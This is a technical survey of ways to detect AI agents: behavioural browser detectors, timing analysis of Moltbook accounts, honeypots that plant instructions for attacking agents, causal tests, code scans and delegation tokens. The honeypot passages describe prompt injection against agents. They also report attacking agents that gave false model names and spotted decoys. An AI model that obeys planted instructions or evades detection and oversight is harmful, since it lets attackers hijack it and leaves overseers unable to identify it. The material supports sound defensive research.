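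The researchers first trained four detectors only on people and conventional bots. Three labelled 30% to 39% of the agent sessions as human. The fourth labelled every agent session as a bot, but relied on incidental signs such as missing scroll events. When the researchers added agents to the training data as a third class, their detectors recognized every agent session.

In the most realistic disguise, the agent's pointer followed paths recorded from real people, adjusted to fit each page, with human timing. The detectors still recognized all 524 of these sessions because Playwright still generated the clicks and scrolls in its own way. The rate of mouse-movement events and the variation in how long the mouse button stayed down were together enough to find every agent.

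Choudhary and colleagues also designed four features to capture an agent's habit of pausing while the model decides and then acting in a burst. They could remove all four without missing an agent. They conclude that their detector identifies the automation tool rather than the model's reasoning. An agent that controls the mouse and keyboard through the operating system instead of Playwright might therefore escape detection, though the researchers didn't test one. An ordinary script that uses Playwright might also raise a false alarm.

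Scripts that click and type through a real browser without any model are common. Web developers use them to test that a login page or checkout form still works after an update. These scripts behave much like browser agents. Choudhary and colleagues couldn't measure how hard it is to tell the two apart, because their bots were simulated by a program that drew each bot's features from chosen statistical distributions.

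For *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) recorded 720 visits to a shopping website by 12 people, six kinds of real script and three kinds of agent. Some scripts used the same browser tools as the agents to pass as them. For each test, Xu and Li held back the data from one shopping task and four of the people, and trained four types of classifier on the rest.

All four classifiers identified all 24 human visits correctly, and their only errors were between scripts and agents. Two labelled about 13% of the 360 script visits as agents (46 and 47 visits). A third mistook seven of the 216 agent visits for scripts, and the fourth made no errors. At a 13% false positive rate, a company whose test suite made 2,000 visits a night would get about 260 false alarms from them. The company could exclude its known test accounts, but an employee's private script could still be mistaken for an agent.

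The correct classifications show that an agent and a script can differ even when they share a tool. Agents typically waited 3.2 seconds between requests, compared with 0.4 seconds for scripts. But Xu and Li consider request timing unreliable because a programmer could add a delay to a script with one line of code. The experiment also used the same scripts and agents for training and testing, so it doesn't show how the classifiers would handle unfamiliar ones.

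### Unfamiliar agents and unusual people

None of the four interaction studies trained a classifier on several agents and then tested it on a different one. FP-Agent must assign every visitor to one of its seven agents or to the human class. A new agent that moved the pointer in a single jump would probably not pass as human, since all seven agents did the same. But three of Choudhary and colleagues' two-class detectors classified 30–39% of agents as human, which shows that such detectors don't reliably classify an unfamiliar kind of visitor as "not human".

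New versions of a known agent can cause the same problem. In the FP-Agent study, ChatGPT Agent pasted its text, which was one of the clearest signs. In the MARK study, which used a later OpenAI model, ChatGPT typed each character. Skyvern typed the last part of its text in the first study and produced no keystrokes during input in the second. The products and settings also differed between the studies, so the model may not have caused these changes. A rule based on pasting or on Skyvern's 10-millisecond rhythm would still have stopped working within months.

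People can also produce the signs of an agent. A password manager fills in a name and password without any keystrokes, much as Claude for Chrome fills in a field. An accountant may paste dozens of figures from a spreadsheet into a form. A touchscreen has no pointer to move between taps. One such sign shouldn't outweigh a session full of human mouse movements, but it may if the detector gives pasting a lot of weight.

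The risk is greater for people who use accessibility software. Dictation software can insert a whole phrase at once, and someone who uses a screen reader may never touch the mouse. Their sessions could show both main signs of an agent throughout. None of the studies tested such users, and the human samples came largely from students, other volunteers and people solving visual puzzles. A detector with a low overall false positive rate could still mistake the same few disabled employees for agents every day.

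### Sessions shared by a person and an agent

In an office, a person and an agent will often share one session. The employee signs in, the agent fills in the expenses form, and the employee corrects an amount and presses "submit". A detector would then need to label each part of the session separately. The interaction studies gave each session a single label, and none included sessions in which a person and an agent took turns.

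When an employee and an agent share a session, its averages can match neither of them. Suppose the employee types 60 characters with an average gap of 120 milliseconds, and the agent types 240 with an average gap of 0.6 milliseconds. The session average is about 24 milliseconds, which is far shorter than the students' gaps and longer than any of the agents'. Other features can hide the agent entirely. If the employee moves the mouse across the page once, the session contains a curved path, even if the agent made every other click.

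A detector could instead score short stretches of activity. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) describes a similar system, which keeps evaluating a visitor and rechecks an earlier clearance when behaviour changes. But short stretches contain less evidence. Wang and colleagues tested shorter periods, but each began at the start of a session with only one participant, so their results don't show how well a classifier would recognize the moment when an agent takes over from a person.

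The browser itself can track agent activity more directly. According to Google Cloud, the agent built into Chrome keeps a work log in the browser tab. Palo Alto Networks' *Prisma Browser* describes a managed browser whose session records show whether a person or an agent performed each action. If these records are accurate, the company doesn't have to guess from typing rhythms. They are most reliable for agents that the browser runs or recognizes. If an unknown program controls the mouse from outside the browser, the records might still attribute its actions to the employee.

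Even a perfect record of who clicked would not show whether the employee approved what was submitted, and request logs have the same limitation. An employee may check the form and approve it in the agent's side panel, which the expenses page can't observe, or may press "submit" without reading anything the agent wrote.

### Monitoring how employees type

To find agents this way, an employer has to record how all its employees type and move the mouse, including those who never use an agent. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), treats this as monitoring workers. Its guidance, *Data protection and monitoring workers*, explicitly covers keystroke monitoring and also applies to people who work from home. Other countries have their own rules, but the UK guidance gives a good idea of what an employer would have to justify.

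The employer needs a lawful basis for collecting the data. Consent is rarely suitable, because employees may feel unable to refuse. The most flexible alternative is "legitimate interests", which involves three tests: whether the employer has a legitimate purpose, whether the monitoring is necessary for it, and whether the workers' interests and rights outweigh it. Security could be a legitimate purpose, but necessity is harder to show, because the employer must choose the least intrusive means that would work.

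According to the ICO (2023), the employer must also explain the monitoring to workers in terms they can understand, keep only relevant information, and provide a worker's data on request. Before starting high-risk monitoring, the employer must formally assess its effects on workers. Keystroke monitoring always requires this assessment, according to CPO Magazine.

Some of the data may need extra protection. The ICO's list of specially protected information includes biometric data used to identify or authenticate someone. A system that checks whether a particular employee is typing would probably use such data, but one that only distinguishes human typing from automated typing may not. The list also includes information about health or disability, and a record that someone never uses a mouse could reveal a disability.

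An employer could reduce the intrusion considerably. The main typing features require only the times when keys are pressed and released, so the script need not record what anyone writes. It could also calculate a few averages in the browser and discard the individual events. The remaining data would still show when employees work, how quickly they type and how often they stop. A manager might later want to use those figures to judge productivity, a different purpose that would need its own justification.

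The ICO gives an example of an employer that suspects some remote workers of starting late and checks on them through their webcams. It considers this likely to be unlawful because the employer could check login times instead, which is less intrusive. The same reasoning applies to browser agents. A company that manages its employees' browsers can list the installed extensions and switch on any agent log that the browser provides, so it would struggle to justify recording everyone's typing to find an agent extension.

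## Timing and active tests of autonomy

A program that starts at three every morning probably has no person at the keyboard. Timing is therefore an obvious place to look for signs of autonomy, and most logs already contain timestamps. An organization can also change something in a program's surroundings and see how it responds. Both methods are meant to show whether the software or a person is choosing the steps, which is hard to tell from process records, network traffic or model requests.

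### Regular and irregular intervals

The usual measure of regularity is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between actions divided by their mean:

CoV = σ / μ

Suppose one program acts at intervals of 30, 31, 29 and 30 minutes, and another at intervals of 5, 90, 2 and 23 minutes. Both have a mean interval of 30 minutes, but the standard deviation is about 0.7 minutes for the first and 35.6 minutes for the second. Their coefficients of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) are therefore about 0.02 and 1.19. A perfect timer has a coefficient of 0, and events that occur at random at a steady average rate have a coefficient of 1.

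In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used this measure to look for human influence on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that wakes them on a timer called a heartbeat. An owner can also tell an agent to post at any time, which interrupts this regular timing. Li calculated the coefficient for the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts in a two-week period, excluding comments.

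| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

Li had no list of accounts known to be human-controlled, so the main check on these labels came from an unplanned shutdown. A security breach forced Moltbook offline on January 31, and owners had to reconnect their agents when it returned on February 3. Li calls this a 44-hour shutdown, although the times given are about 68 hours apart. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first and that the labels therefore reflect a real difference.

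Li also found that 47.9% of active accounts were regular between February 3 and 6, and attributes this to agents on timers resuming before their owners did. Both percentages may be right because they cover different periods, but the explanations for them contradict each other, which makes this check weaker than it looks.

The shutdown may also have created some of the irregularity. An agent with 20 intervals of exactly four hours and one gap of 68 hours has a coefficient of about 1.9, so it would count as human-influenced. Any account that posted before the breach and again soon after the restart would have this gap in its record. Li removed intervals shorter than one second but does not describe correcting for the shutdown.

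Other possible signs of human involvement gave no support. Neither promotional wording nor the owner's Twitter profile had any significant association with timing.

### When agents are irregular

Two months later, *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) applied the same measure to Moltbook and interpreted it the opposite way. Of the 100 most active accounts still posting or commenting at the end of the study, 99 were irregular. Many of these accounts had a median interval of less than a minute, and 26.1% of all intervals were shorter than one second. The paper attributes this pattern to automated programs that act in rapid bursts and then wait.

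The two results are hard to compare directly.

| | Li | Zerhoudi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 9,838 with at least five posts | The 100 most active that persisted |
| Period | 14 days | 40 days |
| Actions | Posts | Posts and comments |
| Intervals under one second | Removed | Kept |
| Irregular if the coefficient is | Above 1.0 | 0.7 or above |

Changing which actions are counted can be enough to reverse the label. Suppose an agent wakes every 30 minutes, publishes one post, and then writes four comments at two-second intervals. Its posts are exactly 30 minutes apart, so their coefficient of variation is 0 and Li's method would label the agent autonomous. If the comments are included, each cycle has four intervals of two seconds and one of 1,792 seconds. The coefficient rises to about 2.0, which both studies would classify as irregular.

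The April results show that irregular timing by itself is poor evidence of a person. The busiest account kept up a median interval of 0.012 seconds over 58,995 actions, which no human could do. The results don't show that Li's percentages are wrong, because the April accounts might look regular if only their posts were counted.

Even posts can be irregular when a model freely decides whether to make them. Suppose an agent checks the forum every 30 minutes and posts only when it finds something interesting. If the chance of posting is *p* at each check, independent of earlier checks, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between posts is √(1 − *p*). The intervals become more irregular as the agent becomes more selective, with a coefficient of 0.87 if it posts after a quarter of its checks and 0.95 if it posts after a tenth. Both values fall in Li's unclear category, although no person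 intervened.

Technical problems add to the irregularity. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) scheduled its own Moltbook agents to run every 20 minutes. When a session hit server or usage limits, the researchers restarted it by hand, sometimes at a different frequency.

It is just as easy to mistake a program that contains no model for an agent, because a timer can start either one. One Moltbook account posted 6,705 comments, most often three seconds apart, and Li suspects an automated script. Even an agent that posts at regular intervals may have little freedom. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write files that set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules, and some owners probably leave much less to the model than others.

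In an organization, regular timing mostly shows what starts a run. The backup agent from the earlier example would look autonomous if a scheduler started it every night and human-influenced if employees started it whenever a backup failed, even though the model would choose every command in both cases. Timing helps identify programs that run unattended, but determining what chooses their steps requires other evidence.

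### Planted instructions

An active test gives a program an input that an agent, a script and a person should handle differently. Moltbook uses such a challenge to keep out people who pose as agents, but it can be wrong. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account, eudaemon_0, that posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, some of them more than 500 characters long and milliseconds apart. Moltbook briefly suspended the account for failing the challenge, then reinstated it.

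Security researchers began using active tests in 2024 to find agents among hackers. Reworr and Volkov (2025), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up honeypots, which are decoy servers that look easy to break into. Their test combined two kinds of evidence:

1. The login message, some files and the output of common commands contained an instruction addressed to a language model. It asked the visitor to run a meaningless command, `cat8193`, before continuing. An ordinary bot has a fixed list of commands and would ignore this request.
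2. The server measured how quickly the visitor responded. Agents built on GPT-4o, a model since superseded, typically took up to 1.7 seconds in laboratory tests, while people needed several seconds to read and type.

The test uses the instruction to tell models from scripts and the response time to tell models from people. Speed alone would not identify agents, because most ordinary bots also responded in under 1.7 seconds.

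In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 interactions and eight potential agents. A slightly earlier summary, *Hunting for AI Hackers*, reported seven visitors that passed only the instruction test and one that passed both. By December 2025, the public dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, three of which passed both tests.

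The test can't count an agent that ignores the instruction, so these totals are not estimates of how many agents attacked the servers. The timing rule can also reject real agents. One visitor obeyed the planted instruction but often waited more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov think this was probably a person, though they can't rule out a slow agent. An agent whose user approved each command would show similar delays.

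Planted instructions have also become less reliable for detecting agents because developers train models to resist them. Criminals use the same technique to hijack agents, for example by hiding commands in a web page. A well-trained model follows the user's instructions and treats text returned by a tool as information. An agent built on such a model will therefore tend to ignore a honeypot's instructions and go undetected by this test.

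*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) describes a decoy server with a planted message that asked attacking agents to report which model they used. Five models attacked the server in 30 runs, and none gave its true name. In all 21 runs that the researchers could assess, the agent recognized the message as an attempt to manipulate it, and in 12 of them it went on to call the server a honeypot or a trap.

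The agents contacted the address in the message 27 times, sending empty replies, placeholders or a false name that the message had suggested. So a planted instruction can provoke a reaction that a fixed script wouldn't produce, but the organization learns very little if nothing happens.

### Requests that an agent has to answer

Pasquini and colleagues replaced the planted message with steps that a visitor must complete to use the service. Their decoy server offers something an attacker wants, such as access keys. To open a connection, the visitor must enter its model name in what looks like an ordinary technical field. It must then write log entries and other short texts before the server releases the keys. The agent entered its true model name in 14 of 15 runs on the same kind of server where the planted message had failed.

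The defender sees only the requests and commands that the agent's tool calls send to the decoy, not the agent's prompts or its messages to the model. If the agent gives no believable name, a classifier compares short sequences of letters in its writing with samples from known models.

To identify the harness, another decoy observes how the visitor's software handles tools:

- It displays several access credentials. Some harnesses hide part of a credential before the model reads it, so the agent sends back a shortened version.
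- It leaves a request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the visitor gives up or moves on.
- It checks whether several requests arrive together or one after another.

| What the decoy identifies | Evidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model, from 15 candidates | Name given by the agent | 84–90% |
| Model, from 15 candidates | Writing alone | 36–54% |
| Model, from 15 candidates | Name, or writing if there is no valid name | 90–92% |
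| Harness, from four candidates | Handling of tools | 92% |

Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time for the model and 25% for the harness. The combined method remained almost as accurate when Pasquini and colleagues tested it on a task or harness it had not been trained on.

It still depends heavily on honest answers. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, accuracy based on the name fell from 95% to 8%. Accuracy based on writing fell only from 81% to 77%. (These writing scores come from one decoy and one task, so they aren't comparable with the range in the table.)

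These results don't show how well the method would separate agents from other software, because Pasquini and colleagues tested it only on agents. A credential that comes back shortened in the style of a known harness would be good evidence of an agent, since a script that copied the original would send it back whole. But two of the four harnesses, Claude Code and OpenCode, don't hide credentials, and the home-made backup script wouldn't either unless its author had added that feature.

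Identifying the harness also does not show who chose the steps. The same credential would come back in the same shortened form even if a developer read and approved each command.

### Would it act differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a more direct test by defining an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

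Their main example is a mouse between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chooses with probability *p* = 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability *q* = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of finding the cheese is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If an experimenter changes *q* to 0.1, the two chances swap. After learning this over repeated trials, a mouse that wants the cheese will start choosing left.

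The change in behaviour is not enough, since the mouse might be reacting to something else, such as a new smell. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a control in which the choice has no effect. If the floor carried the mouse to a random square whatever it chose, moving the cheese should no longer change its choice. In simplified notation, let π(*w*) be the system's policy after it has had a chance to learn about a world *w*. For two worlds that reward different actions, an agent satisfies two conditions:

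- π(*w*₁) ≠ π(*w*₂) when its actions affect the outcome
- π(*w*₁) = π(*w*₂) when they don't

Whether a thermostat counts as an agent under this definition depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. The thermostat together with its designers is one, because the designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring.

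A trained model with fixed parameters is similar to the thermostat. In an agent loop, however, the harness feeds the results of each action back into the prompt, so the session as a whole can change its behavior. The session is therefore a natural unit to test.

### A test on a staging copy

Suppose a company has found a program that repairs failed backups and wants to know whether it chooses its own steps. It could test the program on a staging copy, a separate server with the same software and settings but no real customer data. The program needs access to its usual model service, if it has one, and no person should be able to guide it during the test. The test then has three parts:

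1. In version A of the server, the disk is full and deleting temporary files makes room for the backup. The company runs the program five times and records what it does.
2. In version B, another program restores the temporary files as soon as they disappear, so only compressing old logs makes room. The usual disk commands show this. The company runs the program five more times.
3. The company repeats both versions with a disk that refuses all changes and reports this clearly. Neither action can now help, so any remaining difference in behaviour must have another cause, such as an unintended difference between the copies.

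| Program | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Backup agent | Deletes files | Finds that deletion fails, then compresses logs |
| Fixed script | Deletes files | Deletes files and stops when the backup fails |
| Script with a fallback rule | Deletes files | Deletes files, then compresses logs |

Repeating the test matters because a model may act differently under identical conditions. Suppose the program compresses logs in all five runs of version B and in none of the five runs of version A. If the change had made no difference, a complete split like this, in either direction, would occur only about once in 126 times.

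Production logs can't replace this experiment. In normal conditions, deleting files works, so the agent and the fixed script leave the same record, which doesn't show what either would have done if deletion had failed. Kenton and colleagues assume that the tester can run experiments, and they leave open when ordinary observations are enough, as a question for future work. In simulations for *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), researchers changed hidden variables and watched only the agent's decisions. From these they worked out with high accuracy how the variables were connected, even when the agent made some poor choices.

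An accidental change in production sometimes gives the company a natural experiment, but other things often change at the same time. If deletion stopped working one night and the program behaved differently the next night, the model might have adapted, or an employee might have edited the script. The Moltbook shutdown had this problem too, because an agent's return depended partly on how soon its owner reconnected it.

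### Ordinary software that adapts

The script with a fallback rule passes this test even though its programmer chose every step in advance. More sophisticated software would also pass, such as a load balancer that divides requests among servers, measures how quickly each one responds, and sends more work to the fastest. If the company slowed that server down, the load balancer would change its choices. If its choices had no effect on response times, changing them would serve no purpose. By the causal definition, the load balancer could count as an agent, although it contains no language model.

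The company should combine the definition with evidence that the program uses a language model, since the definition was not meant to identify language models. Even then, the nightly script that asks a model only for a summary could meet both criteria because of an unrelated fallback rule.

A better test would use changes that the programmer is unlikely to have foreseen. For example, the company could move the backup folder and leave a plain-English note in the old location saying where it went. The backup agent could read the note and use the new folder, while a script could do so only if someone had written a rule for such notes. The note states a fact that the program needs for its task and gives no orders, so training a model to resist planted instructions should not make it ignore the note. Nobody has yet measured how often tests like this would misclassify an organization's software.

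A real agent can also fail an active test. Kenton and colleagues' method detects a decision only if the changed outcome matters to the agent, the change makes a different action better, and the agent can respond to it. An agent that never checked the disk again after deleting the files would look like a fixed script. Agents may also recognize a test. In 20 of the 60 runs that compared planted messages with required fields, the agent discovered that the decoy's computer name contained the word "trap".

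The choice of what to record also affects the answer. If a decision is missing from the data but its direct effects are present, the method can label those effects as decisions. Suppose a coding assistant fails to delete some logs, and the developer tells it to compress them instead. A tester who recorded only the commands the assistant ran would see it adapt and might credit it with the developer's choice. The staging test therefore has to exclude people.

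Running the program unattended can also show whether it needs approval. If it stops at its first command and waits for a click, it isn't fully autonomous in that configuration. The result applies only to the settings the company tested, since users can often switch approvals off.

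## Source code, accounts and declared identities

The staging test only works on a program the company has already found. The company can search source code for candidates, but it rarely has the code for software it rents. For that software, it depends more on account records and on what the vendor discloses.

### Two short programs

A code search often starts with imported libraries, because a program that uses a model provider's official library has to name it. Suppose a repository, the shared store where a team keeps its code, contains two short Python programs. The first sends a log to a model and returns a summary:

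```python
import openai

def summarize(log, model):
    client = openai.OpenAI()
    return client.responses.create(model=model, input="Summarize: " + log)
```

The second sends a task to a web address, runs whatever command comes back, adds the output to the history, and repeats:

```python
import json, requests, subprocess

job = json.load(open("job.json"))
history = [job["task"]]
while True:
    command = requests.post(job["url"], json=history).text
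    if command == "done":
        break
    result = subprocess.run(command, shell=True, capture_output=True, text=True)
    history += [command, result.stdout]
```

A search for model libraries flags the first program, which isn't an agent because the model never chooses an action. It misses the second, which imports only general-purpose libraries. A search for loops that pass web replies to a shell would find the second program but couldn't show whether it is an agent, because that depends on the address in `job.json`. The same code is an agent if the address belongs to a relay that passes the history to a language model, and an ordinary automation script if it belongs to a server that hands out a fixed list of commands.

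The company might not write `job.json` until it deploys the program, so even a complete search of the repository wouldn't show whether the program is an agent. Programs that load their tools at run time cause the same problem. Such a program is a chatbot if its list of tools is empty and an agent if the list includes a shell.

Imports are also very common. Canale and Soulis cite a count of more than 1.1 million public repositories that use a library for calling language models. In *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget*, Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak (2026) examined 574 established Python projects that used LangGraph, a popular library for building agents, and included a Dockerfile, which describes how to package a program to run on a server. In 82 of them (14%), the deployed software didn't run a LangGraph program from that project. Some never started the program, and others ran only a model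 server.

Two of the researchers independently judged 148 of the projects and disagreed about 11, so even a careful reader can't always tell what a deployment runs. They checked whether the LangGraph program ran, not whether a model chose its steps, and LangGraph can also run fixed workflows. The share of false alarms could therefore be higher than 14% if "agent" means only a program whose steps a model chooses.

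### Following tools through the code

A more thorough scanner works out how the parts of a program fit together. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFlow*, describe one that examines Python code without running it:

1. It looks for 143 constructs from five agent libraries, such as the commands that create an agent or register a tool.
2. It traces each name back to its definition, so that a tool on an agent's list leads to the code or service behind it.
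3. It builds a graph that connects each agent to its instructions, model, tools, memory and approval rules.

In one example, a research agent can hand work to a second agent, which can send email. The code requires approval for every email, so the graph shows an approval step between the second agent and the email tool. Source code can therefore provide evidence about approval that process records and model requests mostly lack. But the graph shows only what the program permits, not whether the model will ever try to send an email.

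Scanners can give very different counts of the agents in the same code. Across 100 projects, AgentFlow listed 784 agents, while three existing inventory tools listed 141, 17 and none. The tool that listed none mainly reports models and software packages. A company's total could therefore depend mostly on which scanner it uses, though these counts don't establish which tool is right.

All 100 projects used one of the five libraries, so the comparison doesn't cover home-made agents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that AgentFlow is less effective on structures that developers design themselves. They also examined 100 agents that had powerful tools but no security risks reported by AgentFlow, and found nine risks it had missed. The causes included home-made command functions and tools attached at run time, which could plausibly make AgentFlow also miss a whole agent.

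Ordinary software inventories can also miss components. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) tested five tools that generate a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program. The tools often recognized components installed by a package manager, but missed more of those added while the program was being built or was running. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes an agent bill of materials that would also list standing instructions, stored memory and connected tool servers. An ordinary inventory may not list these because they don't have to belong to a software package.

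Repositories can also contain a project's MCP configuration files, such as `.mcp.json`, which name the tool servers that an agent may start. Agent Detector's catalog covers only the MCP files in a user's profile, so a repository search can find servers that the endpoint scan misses. A stored key for a model service is another clue. It shows that someone planned to call a model, but the key may have expired, and a program that receives its key at startup has none in its code. *Agent Audit* (2026) describes a scanner that checks Python code, MCP files and stored credentials together.

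### Traces of coding agents

Repositories also contain traces of the coding agents that helped write them. These traces can show which teams use coding agents, but not whether the finished software is itself an agent. A developer can use Claude Code to write a payroll calculator that contains no model.

The best measurements of code search concern these traces. *AgentTorrent* (Baltes, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,901 active public projects for the configuration files of six coding agents, such as `CLAUDE.md`, which gives Claude Code instructions about a project. It found configuration files in 10,944 projects (27%), with an estimated precision of 99.87% (95% confidence interval 94.4% to 100%).

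The researchers also checked for configuration that the search had missed. In 100 projects with detected files, the search had found 383 of 386 items. Of 200 projects with no detected files, one had configuration. At the upper end of the confidence interval, the search would have missed 833 projects overall and still found about 93% of the projects that had configuration. Claude judged these samples and had also helped develop the search rules, so it may have repeated its own mistakes.

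These results are so good largely because vendors document the file names. A search for employees' private scripts probably wouldn't work as well. Even with documented names, 2,820 projects contained only files that several products can read, such as `AGENTS.md`, so their configuration didn't show which agent the developers used.

Agents can also leave traces in commits, the saved changes that make up a project's history. Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories for four kinds of trace and checked samples by hand (*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, 2026). The table gives the precision for their most recent data, from April 2026.

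| Trace | Example | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | A commit from Claude's email address | 100% |
| Text in the commit message | "Generated with Claude Code" | 90.5% |
| Addition to the author's name | "(aider)", for the coding agent Aider | 86.8% |
| Configuration file | `CLAUDE.md` | 92.0% |

Rules that match author names can mistake people for agents. A rule that looked for authors called "Claude" was wrong about all eight commits in one sample and four of the eight in another, because some developers are named Claude.

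A search can have high precision and still miss most of an agent's activity. In the data up to late 2025, searches for Claude Code's own account and for its text in commit messages together found 850,157 commits, but the account search alone found only 28,154 of them (3.3%). The results also depend on the type of record searched. Codex appeared in 814,522 pull requests (proposed changes that a developer can review) but only 843 commits. Claude Code appeared in only 5,137 pull requests, far fewer than its commits. A company that searched only one type of record could conclude that its developers hardly used one of the two products.

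Khosravani and Mockus don't know how many agent commits their methods missed. In a random sample of 1,000 commits, Baltes and colleagues found 18 of the 19 that credited an agent, but an agent's uncredited commit looks like the developer's own work. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that developers can switch off all such traces in an agent's settings.

A configuration file doesn't prove that a project used the agent either. Among 21,078 projects with Claude configuration, Khosravani and Mockus found commits by Claude in 63.6%. Developers of the other projects may have used Claude without leaving a signature, or added the file and never used Claude.

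### An agent with an employee's token

Account records cover rented software as well as the company's own, and show which programs have permission to act. An administrator can usually list three kinds of credential:

- **Service accounts** belong to software instead of a person. Agents use them, but so do nightly backups, payroll systems and many other ordinary programs.
- **OAuth grants** record that an employee has allowed an application to use an account. OAuth is a standard that gives the application an access token, a temporary pass, so that it doesn't need the employee's password.
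- **API keys** let a program call a service. A key for a model service is evidence that its holder uses a model, but a key for a storage service reveals nothing about one.

These lists show only who is allowed to act. To find out who acted, the company has to check the audit log, where each service records the actions it carried out. The log doesn't always distinguish an agent from an employee. For example, suppose the employee now asks the backup script to delete old backups from the company's cloud storage.

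1. That morning, the employee signed in to the storage service's command-line program, which saved an access token on the laptop. The token names the employee as the user and the command-line program as the application.
2. The script sends the employee's request to a model, which replies with a command to delete last year's backup.
3. The script runs the command. The command-line program finds the saved token and sends it to the storage service with the deletion request.
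4. The storage service checks that the token is valid and that the employee may delete the file, then deletes it.
5. The audit log records the time, the employee's account, the command-line program, the laptop's address and the name of the file.

All these fields could have been the same if the employee had typed the command. In step 3, the command-line program uses a token that names only the employee and the program, so the storage service never learns what started the command. Better analysis of the log can't recover that information, although the laptop's process records might still show that Python started the command.

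*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this arrangement impersonation. *AI Identity* (2026) argues that it destroys accountability, and that API keys with broad, lasting permissions do the same. Other arrangements preserve more information:

| Who or what deletes the file | User in the log | Evidence of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Employee, by hand | Employee | None, correctly |
| Agent with the employee's saved token | Employee | None |
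| Agent product with its own OAuth grant | Employee | The product's name, if the log records applications |
| Agent with its own service account | Service account | The account's name, but not the employee who gave the task |
| Agent with an "on behalf of" token | Employee | The agent's identity, in a separate field |

An OAuth grant to a known agent product is therefore a useful lead, but it shows only that an employee gave permission, perhaps months ago, not that the agent has done anything. The backup script wouldn't appear on the list of grants, because it borrowed a token from another program.

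### Recording both identities

An "on behalf of" token names both the employee and the agent. To get one, the agent needs an identity of its own, which the company registers with its authorization server, the system that issues tokens. The agent then sends the server its own credential and the employee's original token. The server checks both and issues a new token, whose main fields might look like this:

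```json
{
  "sub": "employee-4127",
  "act": { "sub": "backup-agent" }
}
```

The outer `sub` (subject) field identifies the employee whose authority the agent is using, and the `act` (actor) field identifies the agent. The storage service can log both, so an investigator can tell this deletion from one the employee made by hand. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) names the underlying standard as OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693).

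The method also works when an agent passes a task to another agent. If the backup agent asked a file agent to do the deletion, the token could name the file agent as the current actor and put the backup agent in a second `act` field inside the first. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that recording such a chain doesn't automatically narrow the permissions at each step. A proposed extension, *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), would add fields for the delegation's purpose and limits.

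The exchange restores the distinction in the log only if the agent uses the new token. A script that can still read the employee's original token could skip the exchange and act as the employee. Services can require proof that a token's user holds a particular secret key, which makes a stolen token useless on another computer. But the backup script runs on the same laptop with the employee's rights, so it may be able to use that key too. The company therefore has to keep the original token away from the agent, for instance by running the agent under a separate account.

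A separate identity doesn't prove that a model is involved. The authorization server checks that a program holds the credential registered to "backup-agent", but a fixed script could hold the same credential. Xu and Li make this point about authenticated agents on the web and suggest testing separately whether a model is involved.

Tokens can provide some evidence of human approval. *AI Identity* describes a method in which the agent asks the identity provider for permission, the provider sends a prompt to the employee's phone, and the agent receives a token only if the employee approves. If the company required a new approval for each deletion, the records would show that a person had approved each one, whereas a single approval covering a whole afternoon would show only that the employee had let the agent start.

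### Declared identities

Some agents also identify themselves in their activity records or in the requests they send to websites. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, has fields for an agent's name and identifier, and for steps such as model requests and tool calls. A program that fills in these fields can link all the steps of a run. The backup agent's record would show the loop directly, so no one would have to infer it by matching requests at a gateway.

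However, the developer or the agent library has to add these records, and the standard doesn't verify them. A fixed script could use the label "agent", and the employee's private script probably wouldn't produce any records. OpenTelemetry is therefore better for monitoring agents the company already knows about than for discovering new ones.

Web Bot Auth makes a declaration harder to forge. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe it in a draft standard from September 2026:

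1. An agent's provider creates a secret signing key and publishes the matching public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request and includes that address. The signature covers the name of the website it is visiting and has an expiry time, which the draft recommends setting no more than 24 hours ahead.
3. The website fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the covered parts of the request. It doesn't prove who operates the software, whether the software is harmless, or whether the website should allow the request. If the signature covers only the required parts, anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it for other pages on the same website until it expires.

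A signature also doesn't prove autonomy. The draft uses "agent" for automated web clients in general and gives curl, a simple program for fetching web pages, as an example. A script that checks a competitor's prices every morning could sign its requests without using a language model. The protocol also doesn't cover the user or any delegation, so a signed request to the expenses system wouldn't show which employee gave the agent its task.

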